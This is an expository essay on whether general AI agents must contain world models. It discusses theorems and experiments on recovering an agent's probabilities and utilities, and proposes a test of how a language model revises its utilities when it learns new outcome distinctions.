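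Suppose an agent treats patients with a drug whose cure rate we don't know. Before it treats the next ten patients, it must commit to one of two goals, curing more than k of them or curing at most k. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal. If it chooses "more than 5" when k is 5, but "at most 6" when k is 6, it is acting as though the cure rate were between about 0.55 and 0.65. With 100 patients, the same method would narrow the range to about one percentage point. By repeating this for every action and state, we could recover all the agent's probabilities without looking inside it. The longer the goals it can handle, and the less often it fails, the more accurate the recovered model must be.

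The theorem assumes a fully observable environment with a finite set of states and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment.

If Richens and colleagues are right, engineers can't build a very general agent without a world model. But their theorem takes the set of states as given, as Savage did. The proof recovers the probabilities of moving between those states and doesn't show that an agent could add a state or notice that one state was really two. The theorem also applies only to agents that already reach their goals reliably, and experiments would have to establish whether a particular language model does.

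### Kepler without Newton

Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them by gravity. Both accounts predict where Mars will be next month, but only Newton's covers a falling apple. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues used this difference to test a neural network. They trained it to predict planets' positions, then gave it a small amount of data on a related task and examined how it generalised. A network that had learned Newton's laws should easily learn the forces acting on the planets.

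The network predicted orbits very accurately but failed to recover the forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that this was true even of a network the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, trained on 20 billion *tokens*, the small units such networks divide their data into.

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on the board game Othello and on movement along a lattice. These networks tended to generalise based on which moves were legal next rather than on the full position. Two Othello boards can differ in many pieces and still allow the same moves. A network that treats them as alike can still predict a legal move, but it would do worse at predicting who is winning. The doctor made a similar mistake when she treated lasting recoveries and remissions as the same state.

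These failures don't contradict Richens and colleagues' theorem. The orbit network predicted positions and had no goals to reach. An agent could also have accurate probabilities for every move between positions and still know nothing about forces, because the theorem guarantees only the probabilities. Knowing the forces matters when the situation changes, for instance when somebody adds a planet. Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on their test were also better at learning new tasks that depended on the same underlying model.

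The failure of a GPT-2-sized network is weak evidence about much larger systems, and it may be due to how Vafa and colleagues trained the network. *From Kepler to Newton* examines this second possibility and argues that a network's built-in tendencies help determine which world model it learns.

### What would test a changing list?

Mazeika and colleagues predicted choices that their program hadn't seen, but those choices were new pairings of outcomes already on the list. A utility function that fits 500 outcomes perfectly doesn't constrain the utility of a 501st, just as the doctor's utilities for cure, no change and harm didn't constrain the utility of "cured but deaf". It also doesn't show whether a model would revise its utilities sensibly after learning that what it had treated as one outcome was really two.

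The following experiment would test this.

1. Invent an illness and two drugs, so that the model can't already know the relevant distinctions from its training. List three outcomes, "recovered", "no change" and "harmed", with the doctor's original probabilities, and fit utilities to the model's choices among lotteries over them.

2. Tell the model that "recovered" covers lasting recoveries and remissions. Of drug A's 0.6, lasting recoveries make up 0.55. Of drug B's 0.8, they make up 0.4.

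3. Fit the utilities again, with the two kinds of recovery listed separately.

4. Give a second group of conversations an irrelevant fact of the same length instead. This control is essential, because irrelevant details alone can change the answers. Give a third group the detailed list from the start.

We can then compare the results with the rules for awareness growth. The model's preference between "no change" and "harmed" should stay the same, since the news doesn't affect either. If the model assigns a utility of 1 to a lasting recovery and 0.6 to a remission, Jeffrey's averaging formula gives 0.97 for "recovered on drug A" and 0.8 for "recovered on drug B". A model that is told about the distinction halfway through should end up with the same utilities as one that had it from the beginning, because both end up with the same information. To test expansion instead of refinement, we could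 reveal a fourth outcome and ask for probabilities as well. The probabilities of the old outcomes should keep their ratios unless the news is evidence about those outcomes.

Parts of this experiment have been run. Buchanan and Foster added an option to the list, but it was of a familiar kind and involved no new distinction to learn. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with the average utility over individual candidates, and found that the two were closer in more capable models. This tests Jeffrey's formula, but none of the candidates were new to the models. It is unclear whether anyone has run the whole experiment.

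A harder version would leave out step 2, where we tell the model that "recovered" covers two conditions. We would instead give it a year of patients' records, in which some of the recovered patients fall ill again, and ask it which drug to prescribe. To choose well, it would have to discover the distinction itself, as the doctor did.
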